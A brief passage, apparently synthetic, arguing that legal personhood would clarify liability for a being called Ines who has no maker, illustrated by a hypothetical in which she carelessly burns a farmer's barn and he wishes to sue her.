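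Legal personhood would make responsibility clearer in Ines's case, because she has no maker whose role in her actions it could hide. If she carelessly burned down the farmer's barn, he would want to sue, but he could sue her only if the law treated her as a person.
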